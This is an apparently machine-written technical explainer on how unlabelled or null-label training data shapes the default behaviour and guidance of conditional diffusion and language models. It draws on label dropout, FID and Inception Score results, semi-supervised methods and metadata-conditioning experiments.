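# The role of unconditional training data in conditionally trained generative models

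## Background: generating with and without a label

A conditional generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new data, such as images, text or robot arm movements, to fit a label. The label, or condition, is an extra input that specifies the kind of output the user wants. It may be a class name such as "malamute", a caption, the web address a text came from, a quality rating, or a system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins).

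Developers train conditional generative models mostly on examples paired with labels. Many also include unlabelled examples, which give the model an unconditional mode, its behaviour when it receives no label. The choice and number of unlabelled examples affect what the model does by default and how much control a user has over it.

### Conditional and marginal distributions

A generative model learns a probability distribution over possible outputs x, and to generate is to draw a sample from that distribution. With a label c, the distribution in question is the conditional one, p(x|c), which covers only the outputs that go with c. The marginal distribution p(x) ignores the labels. It is the average of the conditional distributions, weighted by how common each label is:

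p(x) = Σ p(c) p(x|c)

Suppose a collection contains 800 photographs of dogs and 200 of cats, and 70% of the dog photographs and 10% of the cat photographs show an outdoor scene. A model that has learned this collection perfectly will produce an outdoor scene 10% of the time when given the label "cat". When given no label, it will produce a dog 80% of the time and an outdoor scene 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58).

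The averaging applies to probabilities, so each unlabelled sample is still a dog or a cat, not a blend. The marginal also depends on the proportion of dogs to cats. With 500 photographs of each animal, the chance of an outdoor scene drops to 0.40, although both conditional distributions are unchanged. The calculation assumes that the unlabelled training examples are a fair sample of the collection. If the developer had removed the labels from only the cat photographs, the model's unconditional mode would produce cats.

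### Language models: a label is more text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

In autoregressive generation, the network takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network to assign a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text.

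A model can be conditioned on a label without changing its architecture, because the label can be text placed before the sequence. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. Every factor in the product above then also depends on the code, starting with the factor for the first token. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the Reviews code, and a passage with a scream and a weeping spider under the Horror code.

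Every sequence in CTRL's training data began with a control code. A user can still leave the code out, since "no label" in a language model is just the absence of some text. But training included no such inputs, so the training objective does not determine how the model should handle them.

### Diffusion models: removing noise in steps

Many image generators are diffusion models. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made practical, a fixed procedure destroys an image by adding random noise in 1,000 small steps, and a network learns to undo the damage. The destroying half involves no learning, and a formula jumps straight to any step t:

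x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise of the same size, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. Their schedule gives the image a weight of about 0.006 at the last step, so almost none of the image remains.

In each training iteration, the program picks an image, a step t and some noise at random, and mixes them using the formula. The network receives the mixture and t, and outputs an estimate of the noise, called the noise prediction and written ε_θ(x_t, t). The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this prediction and the noise it added.

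Generation starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards:

x_{t−1} = [x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √(1 − β_t) + a little fresh noise

β_t is step t's share of the noise, and it ranges from 0.0001 to 0.02 in the experiments. Because β_t is small, the sampler subtracts only a small multiple of the predicted noise at each step. It then rescales the result and adds some randomness. The last step adds no randomness, and its output is the final image.

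The network cannot recover the noise exactly, because many different clean images could have produced the same mixture. The prediction that minimizes squared error is an average over all these possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one is. This average contains information about the whole distribution. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that noise prediction gives the local direction in which to correct a noisy sample so that it looks more like data.

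The exact form of that direction is the score, ∇ log p(x_t), the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. It points the way in which a small change to the noisy image raises its probability fastest, or, in the account of Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, the way to nudge a sample towards likelier regions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, state the link as

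ε_θ(x_t) ≈ −σ_t ∇ log p(x_t)

where σ_t is the weight on the noise, √(1 − ᾱ_t) in the notation above. The minus sign is there because noise leads away from the data and the score leads back.

A network can learn the score of an unknown distribution from noise added to single images. Fu and Wang (2026) prove this in *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* by showing that the loss computed on individual images and the loss computed on the true score differ only by a constant, so the same network minimises both. They also give formulas that convert other common training targets, such as the clean image or a "velocity" between noise and image, into the score. Results for noise prediction therefore also apply to models that predict these other targets.

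The network takes the label as an additional input. Given a label c, its output ε_θ(x_t, c) approximates the score of the conditional distribution. Unlike a language model, the network still needs a value for its label input when generating without a label, so developers reserve a special value called the null label. If training paired the null label with a representative sample of the data, the network's output for it approximates the score of the marginal distribution.

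The two kinds of score have a simple relation. Differentiating the formula for p(x) gives

∇ log p(x) = Σ p(c|x) ∇ log p(x|c)

so the unlabelled score is an average of the labelled ones, weighted by how probable each label is given the noisy image at hand. To put numbers on it, shrink a noisy image to a single number x. Let the dogs follow a normal distribution centred on −2 and the cats one centred on +2, each with variance 1, and keep the mix of 80% dogs. At x = 0, halfway between, the dog score is −2 and the cat score is +2. The position itself favours neither animal, so the weights are just the shares in the data, and the unlabelled score is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2, a pull towards the dogs. With equal numbers of each animal it would be 0.

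At x = 2, in the middle of the cats, however, the cat score is 0 and the unlabelled score is about −0.005, so the label adds almost nothing once a noisy image is clearly a cat. The labelled and unlabelled predictions differ most where the image could still become either animal, which is also where the mix of the training data most influences the unlabelled prediction.

### FID and Inception Score

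Experiments on image generators often use two automatic measures. Both rely on Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard dataset of about 1.2 million labelled images.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, introduced the Inception Score to stand in for human judges. For each generated image x, the Inception network gives a probability p(y|x) to every class y. Averaging these over all the generated images gives p(y). The score is

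IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The score is high when the network is confident about each single image and the images together cover many classes. Higher is better, and Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the possible range runs from 1 to 1,000.

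The formula doesn't use real images, so a generator that produced only one perfect picture per class could score 1,000. Barratt and Sharma give an example with two classes of numbers, normally distributed around −1 and +1, that overlap a good deal. The best possible score goes to a generator that sends half its outputs to minus infinity and half to plus infinity, where the class is never in doubt, rather than to one that reproduces the true data. The measure thus rewards exaggerating the differences between classes. Scores from different papers also need to be compared with care, because the same 50,000 small photographs scored 9.7, 10.9 or 11.2 depending on which version of the Inception network was used.

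The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does bring in real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, took the activations of a late layer of the Inception network as a description of each image, and computed their mean m and covariance matrix C over 50,000 generated images. They did the same for the real images, giving m_r and C_r. The distance is

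FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr( C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^{1/2} )

A lower FID is better. When Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with blur, noise, black rectangles and other disturbances, FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score responded erratically. The covariance terms also make FID sensitive to variety. The generator with one perfect picture per class would get a poor FID because its dogs would all be identical, unlike real dogs. The Inception Score can therefore improve while FID worsens, if images become more recognisable but less varied.

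FID also compares only means and covariances, so it can miss other differences between distributions. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a bell-shaped distribution and a flat one with the same mean and variance, for which the formula gives a distance of zero. FID is also less informative for the best generators. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that real ImageNet photographs held back from training score 1.68 against the training set. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, and a model trained directly on the distance reached 0.72, yet people can still tell generated images from real ones. A difference of a few tenths between two good models therefore probably means little, though a change from 2 to 20 within one experiment means a great deal.

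### Why train without a label?

People using an image generator type a caption, and people using a chatbot usually write beneath the provider's system prompt. If hardly anyone asks a model to generate without such a label, training time spent on unlabelled examples seems wasted.

A model also does not strictly need unlabelled examples to represent the marginal distribution, because the conditional distributions and the label frequencies already determine it. Ho and Salimans point out that with a few classes of known frequency, one can compute the unconditional score from the conditional ones. But this takes one network run per class at every step, or 1,000 runs per step for ImageNet, and free-form captions cannot all be listed. Predicting the unconditional score directly is therefore convenient, though the convenience does not explain why the prediction is useful.

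One possible reason to train a conditional model to generate without labels as well is guidance, a sampling method that moves the conditional prediction further from the unconditional one so that the output fits its label more closely. Guidance needs both predictions at every step, so the model makes unconditional predictions even when the user supplies a label.

Another reason to include some untagged text in training is that language models often receive input without a tag. If a model had been trained only on tagged text, ordinary prose without a tag would be unlike its training data.

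The unlabelled examples in a model's training data determine what it learns to generate when it is given no label. A developer can use this by labelling the bad examples and leaving the good ones unlabelled, so that the model generates good outputs by default.

These answers lead to different choices of unlabelled examples. Standard guidance uses the marginal distribution, so it needs a random sample of the whole dataset, including bad examples. A developer who wants a good default has reason to pick the unlabelled examples by hand.

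## Training one model with and without labels

Guidance needs two predictions, and the simplest way to get them is to train one network to make both. Ho and Salimans do this with label dropout. During training, they replace the labels of a random share of the examples with the null label.

Developers also have examples that never had a label, such as unsorted photographs or untranscribed recordings. They can train the network on these under the null label too. The code for this is much like the code for label dropout, but the network can learn something different.

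### The training algorithm

Ho and Salimans's algorithm repeats six steps until training converges:

1. Draw an image x and its label c from the dataset.
2. With probability p_uncond, replace c with the null label ∅.
3. Draw a noise level λ.
4. Draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size as the image.
5. Mix the two: z = αx + σε.
6. Adjust the network by one gradient step to reduce ‖ε_θ(z, c) − ε‖², the squared error of its noise prediction.

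The noise level λ replaces the step number t used in the previous section. It is the log signal-to-noise ratio, log(α²/σ²), and it determines both weights through α² = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) and σ² = 1 − α². At λ = 0 the image and the noise have equal weight. In the experiments λ ranges from −20, where almost none of the image remains, to 20, where there is almost no noise.

Step 2 is the only addition to ordinary conditional training, and it takes one line of code. The program makes the random choice again each time an image comes up, so no image is permanently unlabelled. With p_uncond = 0.1, a photograph of a malamute that comes up 50 times reaches the network about 45 times with the label "malamute" and about 5 times with the null label.

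The null label is usually another input that the network learns to use. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that in DiT, an image generator built on the transformer architecture, the null label is a learned embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The loss in step 6 is the same for labelled and unlabelled examples and does not define "no label", so the null label gets its meaning entirely from the images that appear with it.

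### Why the null label learns the marginal distribution

Averaged over many iterations, training reduces the quantity

L = (1 − p_uncond) · E‖ε_θ(z, c) − ε‖² + p_uncond · E‖ε_θ(z, ∅) − ε‖²

where E stands for the average over images, noise levels and noise. The network's output for the null label appears only in the second term, so its target depends on which images appear there. Let m(x, c) be the probability that the program hides the label of an image x with label c. By Bayes' rule, the images shown under the null label have the distribution

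p(x|∅) = Σ m(x, c) p(x, c) / P(∅)

where the sum runs over the labels and P(∅) is the overall share of hidden labels. In label dropout, m(x, c) equals p_uncond for every image, and so does P(∅). The two cancel, which leaves Σ p(x, c) = p(x), the marginal distribution.

The clean images under the null label come from p(x), so the theorem of Fu and Wang applies to the marginal distribution. The best noise prediction is therefore −σ ∇ log p(z), where ∇ log p(z) is the marginal score.

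Because p_uncond cancels, it affects how often the network trains on unconditional prediction, but not what the correct prediction is. In the collection of 800 dogs and 200 cats, about 80 dogs and 20 cats lose their labels in each pass through the data when p_uncond is 0.1, and about 400 dogs and 100 cats do when it is 0.5. In both cases, about 80% of the unlabelled images are dogs.

Su, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Conditional Diffusion via Label Augmentation*, prove the same identity for datasets in which some examples never had a label. Their proof requires that whether a label is missing be independent of both the image and its true class, a condition statisticians call "missing completely at random". Label dropout meets this condition because it removes labels at random, but a pool of images that were never labelled may well not.

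### How many labels to drop

The derivation describes an ideal network with unlimited data. A real network uses the same weights for both terms of the loss, so training on one task may worsen its performance on the other. Ho and Salimans tested this on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They trained three models, with p_uncond = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, for 400,000 steps each. For each model, they computed FID and Inception Score at many guidance strengths, using 50,000 generated images per strength.

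As the guidance strength w rises, the Inception Score improves, while FID improves slightly at first and then gets worse. Each model therefore has a curve of FID against Inception Score, and a fair way to compare models is by their FID at the same Inception Score.

| p_uncond | FID without guidance | Inception Score without guidance | Lowest FID at any w | FID at an Inception Score of about 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
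| 0.1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 1.55 | 3.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 52.9 | 1.62 | about 3.3 (interpolated) |
| 0.5 | 2.21 | 47.6 | 1.91 | 4.34 |

The models trained at 0.1 and 0.2 perform about equally well, and the model trained at 0.5 is worse along the whole curve. The gap shrinks under heavy guidance. At an Inception Score of about 225, the 0.5 model's FID is less than half a point higher than the 0.1 model's, but all three models have an FID above 20 at that level.

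Comparing the models at equal guidance strength w would be misleading. At w = 1, the 0.5 model has a better FID than the 0.1 model (9.13 against 12.6) but a worse Inception Score (131 against 170), because the same guidance strength has had less effect on the 0.5 model's samples.

Ho and Salimans conclude that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity. They note a similar result from Dhariwal and Nichol, who found that a small, separate image classifier was enough to steer diffusion models.

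The model at 0.5 may also have done poorly because it had less conditional training, whatever its capacity. In the same 400,000 steps, it was trained on 44% fewer labelled examples than the model at 0.1. A longer training run at 0.5 would help to tell the two explanations apart. The experiment also didn't test any rate below 0.1, so it doesn't show how few unlabelled examples would be enough.

Rates in this range are also used outside image generation. *Electronic Structure Guided Inverse Design Using Generative Models* (2025), which applies the method to materials design, uses p_uncond = 0.2. A speech model described below uses 0.5, but only in a short final phase of training.

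### Separate models and sums over classes

Ho and Salimans mention training a separate unconditional model as one alternative to label dropout. Neither task would then take capacity or training time from the other, but the developer would have to train two models and, if they were the same size, store twice as many parameters. They chose joint training because it is simpler and adds no parameters.

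The other option is to average the class scores, as in the previous section. This takes many network runs and also needs the weights p(c|x_t), which a network that predicts noise does not output.

In *DELTA*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) get such probabilities from the diffusion model itself. For each class, they measure how well the model reconstructs an image under that label at many noise levels, and they turn the errors into class probabilities with Bayes' rule. Because this takes a lot of computation, they developed a way of choosing noise levels that reduces it by a factor of 27.5. Dropping a tenth of the labels takes very little computation by comparison.

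### Examples that never had a label

Label dropout hides labels that the developer already has, and it adds no images. But developers often have more images than labels. A hospital may have thousands of scans but expert annotations for only a few hundred. A model trained only on the annotated scans would miss most of the available information about how scans look.

Su and colleagues permanently give every unlabelled image the null label and train on labelled and unlabelled images together. The network receives the null label as a vector b, and class y as b plus an offset for that class. Unlabelled images update b and the weights that all classes share, but only labelled images update the class offsets.

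They also derive how fast the error of the conditional distributions shrinks as the data grow. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With N_ℓ labelled examples alone, the bound on the error shrinks as

N_ℓ^(−1/2) + N_ℓ^(−β/(2β+d))

and with N_u unlabelled examples added, it shrinks as

N_ℓ^(−1/2) + N_u^(−β/(2β+d))

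Here d is the number of dimensions of the data and β measures how smooth the distribution is. When d is large, the second term shrinks more slowly than the first. With d = 8 and β = 2, its exponent is −1/6. If we leave out constants and logarithms, 1,000 labelled examples reduce the first term to 0.03 but the second only to 0.32. Adding 10,000 unlabelled examples reduces the second term to 0.22.

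The unlabelled examples thus help with the harder task of learning what the data look like in general, and the labels are needed only to separate the classes. The proof assumes, as one of its conditions, that shared weights that give nearly the best marginal prediction are also a good basis for the conditional predictions.

The experiments support this when the unlabelled images come from the same source as the labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Su and colleagues kept the labels of a few thousand images, spread about evenly over the classes, and added up to ten times as many images without labels. They computed FID within each class and averaged the results. This average gets worse when a model draws a horse for a user who asked for a bird, an error that ordinary FID can miss because it pools all the classes.

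| Labelled images | Class-averaged FID, labelled images only | With ten unlabelled images per labelled one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.75 | 14.94 |
| 2,000 | 23.71 | 11.84 |
| 5,000 | 15.32 | 10.09 |

A model trained on 50,000 labelled images reached 8.44. A model trained on 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled images did about as well as one trained on 5,000 labelled images alone. These values are each model's best during training, so they somewhat overstate performance, but the differences between models are large.

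Part of the gain comes from less copying. When trained on 1,000 labelled images alone, the model kept drawing birds with nearly the same silhouette. On a second dataset, of landscapes and city scenes, a model trained on 1,200 labelled photographs produced close copies of some of them. Adding unlabelled images made the output more varied in both cases and lowered the class-averaged FID on the second dataset from 23.51 to 18.69.

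Su and colleagues sampled from the conditional prediction without guidance, so the unlabelled images improved that prediction itself. In Ho and Salimans's experiment, training on more examples under the null label made unguided samples worse. The two results are compatible because raising p_uncond removes the labels from more of the existing training examples, whereas Su and colleagues added new images.

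Instead of using a reserved null label, a model can handle unlabeled examples by skipping the layers that take in labels. *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact* (Gallée et al., 2025) uses this method to generate medical images of lung nodules from a small number of annotated samples and a larger supply of unannotated ones. Annotations such as visual attributes enter the network through cross-attention layers, which the program bypasses for unannotated images. This gives the network an unconditional mode, as a null label would.

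### Filling in the missing labels

A developer can also guess the missing labels. You, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models and Semi-Supervised Learners Benefit Mutually with Few Labels*, do this in a method they call dual pseudo training, which has three stages:

1. A classifier learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, then predicts a "pseudo-label" for every image in the dataset.
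2. A diffusion model trains on all the images with their pseudo-labels and generates new images for each class.
3. The classifier trains again, with the generated images added to the real ones.

On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the diffusion model had an FID of 27.99 when trained without labels. With one real label per class it reached 4.34, and with two it reached 3.44, close to the 3.31 it reached with all the real labels. With two labels per class, the generated images also raised the accuracy of one version of the classifier from 64.9% to 69.5%.

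Some of the fall from 27.99 is due to guidance, which a model without labels cannot use. Guidance alone lowers DiT's FID from 9.62 to 2.27, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*.

FID is also a poor measure of whether the pseudo-labels were right. With two labels per class, the classifiers that supplied the pseudo-labels classified only about two thirds of held-out photographs correctly. Because FID compares whole collections of images, a generator that confuses two breeds of sled dog can still score well. The Inception Score shows a larger gap, at 163 with one label per class, 200 with two and 222 with all of them, but it also ignores which class the user asked for.

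For an unlabelled image, Wu and colleagues' method computes the model's prediction under every class instead of guessing one, averages the predictions weighted by the probability of each class, and trains the model on the error of the average. This is the same sum over classes as before, used in training instead of sampling. If the model assigns a high probability to "cat", the correction goes mostly to its predictions for cats. If the probability is spread over several classes, the correction is too, so a wrong guess does less damage.

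Some images fall between labeled and unlabeled because they have a label that may not fit. *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion* (2024) proposes also giving the network a score for how well each label matches its image. The network learns to rely less on the label when the score is low, so a very low score works much like a null label. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way followed their conditions better than models trained only on the examples with good labels.

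### Speech without transcripts

Text-to-speech models normally learn from recordings paired with transcripts, but audiobooks and podcasts offer far more speech than anyone has transcribed sentence by sentence. *Guided-TTS* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2021) uses this untranscribed speech without a null label or a guess at the missing text.

They trained an unconditional diffusion model on recordings of one speaker, cut into random chunks. A separate classifier learned to recognise phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, from about 960 hours of transcribed recordings of other people. By Bayes' rule,

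∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

where x is the audio and y the sequence of phonemes. The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and the classifier supplies the second. At each sampling step, the unconditional model moves the audio towards natural speech in the speaker's voice, and the classifier moves it towards the right words.

Towards the end of sampling, the unconditional score grew so large that the classifier had almost no effect on the sum, and the model mispronounced the text. Kim and colleagues fixed this by scaling the classifier's term in proportion to the size of the unconditional score.

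On LJSpeech, 24 hours of recordings of one woman, listeners rated the result 4.25 out of 5, the same as Grad-TTS, a comparable model trained with the transcripts. A speech recogniser got about 1% of characters wrong when transcribing either model's output. The method still depended on the transcribed speech of the other speakers. When the classifier was trained on only 1% of that speech, the error rate rose from 1.03% to 4.24%.

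In the successor, *Guided-TTS 2*, Kim, Kim and Yoon (2022) train one diffusion model for many speakers and do use label dropout. The label is an embedding of the speaker's voice that another network computes from the recording, so every recording has a label and none needs a transcript. They first trained the model for a million iterations with the label always present, then for another 100,000 with a learned null embedding replacing it half of the time. If the batch size stayed the same, only about 5% of training examples were unlabelled, compared with the 10% that a constant dropout rate of 0.1 would give.

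For that last phase they compared a 585-hour dataset with a version that added about 6,300 hours of untranscribed audiobooks. When the model imitated a new voice from a ten-second clip without further training, listeners rated the similarity 3.47 with the smaller dataset and 3.51 with the larger. Each rating has a margin of error of almost 0.1, so the extra data made no clear difference to similarity. The model may already have learned most of what it needed in the longer first phase, which used only the smaller dataset.

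### When the unlabelled pool differs from the labelled one

Su and colleagues created their unlabelled pool by removing labels from a single dataset. Real unlabelled data often come from somewhere else. Suppose a developer has N_ℓ labelled images with distribution p_ℓ(x) and N_u images that never had labels, with distribution p_u(x), and also drops labels at rate p_uncond. The distribution under the null label is then

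p(x|∅) = [p_uncond N_ℓ p_ℓ(x) + N_u p_u(x)] / [p_uncond N_ℓ + N_u]

The model always trains on unlabelled images with the null label, but it trains on a labelled image that way only when the program drops its label. At p_uncond = 0.1, an unlabelled image therefore has ten times the weight of a labelled one in unconditional training. Su and colleagues' method does not use label dropout, so the model learns the null label only from the unlabelled pool.

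Adding 1,000 unlabelled photographs, 200 of dogs and 800 of cats, to the labelled pool of 800 dogs and 200 cats lowers the share of dogs from 80% to 50%. If 10% of the labelled photographs are trained under the null label, along with all the unlabelled ones, dogs make up (80 + 200) / 1,100, or about 25%, of the null-label examples.

The new pool changes the unconditional prediction. In the previous section's one-dimensional example, with dogs centred on −2 and cats on +2, the unlabelled score at the midpoint moves from −1.2, a pull towards the dogs, to about +1.0, a pull towards the cats. Guidance depends on the gap between the labelled and unlabelled scores. At the midpoint, this gap grows from 0.8 to about 3.0 for "dog" and shrinks from 3.2 to about 1.0 for "cat". The same guidance strength would now act much more strongly on requests for dogs and much more weakly on requests for cats,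 although neither conditional distribution has changed.

The pools can also differ within each class. For example, the labelled cats might be studio portraits and the unlabelled cats phone snapshots. Wu and colleagues prove that, if labelled and unlabelled images of the same class look alike, the score under "no label" is still an average of the class scores, with weights that reflect the unlabelled pool. Their theorem does not cover this example, because the snapshots and portraits look different.

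The null label then comes to mean "the other dataset", so a user who gives no label will mostly get snapshots. When a user asks for a cat and applies guidance, the image is pushed away from snapshots as well as towards cats, so stronger guidance may add studio lighting that the user didn't request. Su and colleagues leave to future work the case where a label's absence depends on the image or its class, so their results don't show how much harm such a mismatch does in practice.

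A developer can also create a mismatch by accident. You et al. suggest, as a possible improvement, giving the null label to images whose pseudo-labels are doubtful. This would keep many wrong labels out of the conditional training, but a classifier is most often unsure about unusual or cluttered images. Those images would be overrepresented under the null label, and the unconditional prediction would shift towards them.

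As a remedy, the derivation above suggests giving the unlabelled pool its own placeholder label, such as "source B", and applying label dropout to both pools at the same rate. Every example then has the same chance of receiving the null label, so the model learns the marginal distribution of the whole collection under that label.

Labels that a program can compute for every example work the same way. The pseudo-labels in You et al. cover the whole dataset, and the voice embeddings in *Guided-TTS 2* cover every recording, so random dropout applies equally to all examples.

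Computed labels can still be wrong, especially on unfamiliar data. In the *Guided-TTS* experiments, Kim and colleagues also trained Grad-TTS on transcripts from a speech recogniser. On LJSpeech, this worked almost as well as using real transcripts, with a rating of 4.23 against 4.25. On recordings of one male speaker from another dataset, it was rated 3.83, with a character error rate of 2.04%. Guided-TTS, which learned that speaker's voice without transcripts, was rated 4.04, with an error rate of 0.21%.

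## What the model does when no label is given

When a model gets no label, its output resembles the training examples that had none. We derived this for the null label of a diffusion model in the previous section, and it also holds for language models. The model's default output therefore depends on whether the training data included unlabelled examples and on how the developer chose them.

### None, a random sample or a selection

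If every training example had a label, p(x|∅) is undefined, because its formula divides by the share of unlabelled examples, which is zero. In an image generator, the null embedding would still hold its initial random values, because no training step would have adjusted it. CTRL was trained only on text with control codes, but it may well still write fluently when the user leaves the code out, because most of what it learned about English applies either way. The subject and style then depend on how the network happens to generalise.

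If the unlabelled examples are a random sample, as in Ho and Salimans's label dropout, the model's default output imitates the whole dataset, good and bad. Ordinary language-model pretraining is the extreme case, because none of the data is labelled. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models on 3.3 billion tokens of general text and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each unprompted sample was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for a standard model and 0.0011 for a model that learned from the same text with a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence and was given the "good" tag when generating. Both models had seen the same toxic sentences, but the standard model had no way to exclude them from its default output.

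If the developer chose which examples to leave unlabelled, the model imitates those examples when it is given no label. Suppose 10% of the documents in a collection are bad, and the developer uses a detector to label only the bad ones. If the detector is perfect, none of the unlabelled documents are bad. If it finds nine out of ten bad documents, the ones it misses are 1% of the collection and about 1.1% of the unlabelled documents (0.01 / 0.91).

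### How a language model fills in the missing label

These percentages describe what a model writes when it has no text to continue. Usually it is given some text, which contains evidence about the kind of document the text comes from.

Let c be the quality of a document, good or bad, and let ∅ mean that it has no tag. Summing over the possible values of c gives

p(next | prefix, ∅) = Σ p(next, c | prefix, ∅) = Σ p(c | prefix, ∅) p(next | prefix, c, ∅)

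Now assume that bad documents read the same with or without a tag, and that good ones do too. The last factor then no longer depends on whether the tag is missing, which leaves

p(next | prefix, no label) = Σ p(c | prefix) p(next | prefix, c)

where p(c | prefix) refers to the untagged documents. The model in effect estimates how probable each label is, given the text so far, and averages its labelled predictions with those weights. The unlabelled score of a diffusion model is the same kind of average, with a noisy image in place of the prefix. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies this idea to language models in general, which on its account implicitly infer a hidden concept from the prompt.

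Bayes' rule gives the weights, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of bad to good start at their value among the untagged documents. If the cues in the prefix are independent once the quality is known, each one multiplies the odds by how many times more likely it is in bad text than in good. For example, if 10% of the untagged text is bad, the odds start at 1 to 9. A cue that is five times more likely in bad text, such as a slur, raises them to 5 to 9, which is a weight of 36% on "bad". A second such cue raises them to 25 to 9, or 74%.

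| Cues in the prefix | Weight on "bad" if 10% of untagged text is bad | If 1.1% is bad | If none is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 74% | 22% | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | 58% | 0% |

The weights on good and bad text affect the output. Say the next word is an insult 20% of the time in bad text and 0.1% of the time in good text. With 10% bad text and no cues, the model writes an insult 2% of the time, and with two cues, 15% of the time. Its own output also counts as evidence. An insult is 200 times as likely in bad text, so once the model has written one, the weight on "bad" rises from 10% to 96%, making more insults likely.

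The middle column shows why an imperfect detector may seem better than it is. The 1.1% of bad text that the detector missed has little effect when the prompt is neutral, but after three cues the model is more likely than not to continue as bad text would.

If every untagged document is good, the odds of a bad one start at zero, and nothing in the prefix can raise them. An exact learner, a model that reproduces its training distribution perfectly, would then continue even an ugly prefix the way good documents do, perhaps by treating an insult as a quotation in a news report. But if a prefix never occurs in untagged text, the data do not determine how to continue it without a tag, and the model's behaviour again depends on how it generalises.

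### Where real networks depart from the exact learner

A real network cannot keep the weight on bad text at exactly zero, because the softmax gives every token some probability. The network also uses the same parameters for tagged and untagged text, so training on tagged bad examples can change what it writes without a tag. Clean untagged examples can therefore reduce bad behaviour in untagged output without removing all of it. Later fine-tuning on tagged data alone can also degrade an unconditional mode learned earlier.

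Real networks can also be poor at inferring the label. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on artificial text, where they knew every sequence's true label. They generated the text with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that expand a starting symbol step by step into a string. They chose randomly between two sets of rules at each of five levels, so every sequence came from one of 32 grammars. The label listed the first choice, the first three or all five.

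In training, half of the sequences had the label in front, and the other half had uninformative mask tokens in its place. For a comparison model, every sequence had mask tokens instead of a label. The researchers then gave each model the start of a sequence without its label and measured how often the completed sequence was grammatical.

| Choices listed in the label | Accuracy with a 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
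|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when prompted with five tokens, although half of their training sequences had no label. With longer prompts they matched the comparison model, and some did slightly better. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the label from each model's internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five choices, but they could recover the label from the comparison model. Most of that difference had disappeared by 50 or 100 tokens.

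Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the two factors in the formula above. A labelled sequence trains the network to predict text from a known label, p(next | prefix, c), but not to infer the label, p(c | prefix). These models were also trained on fewer unlabelled sequences than the comparison model, but the amount of detail in the label seems to matter more. The model whose label listed one choice had the same mix of labelled and unlabelled sequences as these models, and its average accuracy hardly fell.

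Developers could easily miss this problem because the average next-token loss on unlabelled text was nearly identical for all the models, even at the early positions where the completions went wrong. A single good-or-bad tag is most like the one-choice label, so it may do little harm of this kind. If the result carries over from artificial grammars to real text, web addresses and other detailed labels are a greater risk for short prompts.

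### Image generation without labels

An image generator without a label must also settle on one kind of image as it removes the noise. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) calls the difference between the labelled and unlabelled scores the conditioning gap. It shows that this gap determines how much extra error the model makes without the label.

In principle, leaving out the label should not make images worse. *Visual Chain-of-Thought Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the usual way to compare conditional and unconditional models. The researcher samples labels in proportion to their frequency in the data, generates an image for each, and computes FID on the pooled images without using the labels. A perfect conditional model and a perfect unconditional model would get the same score.

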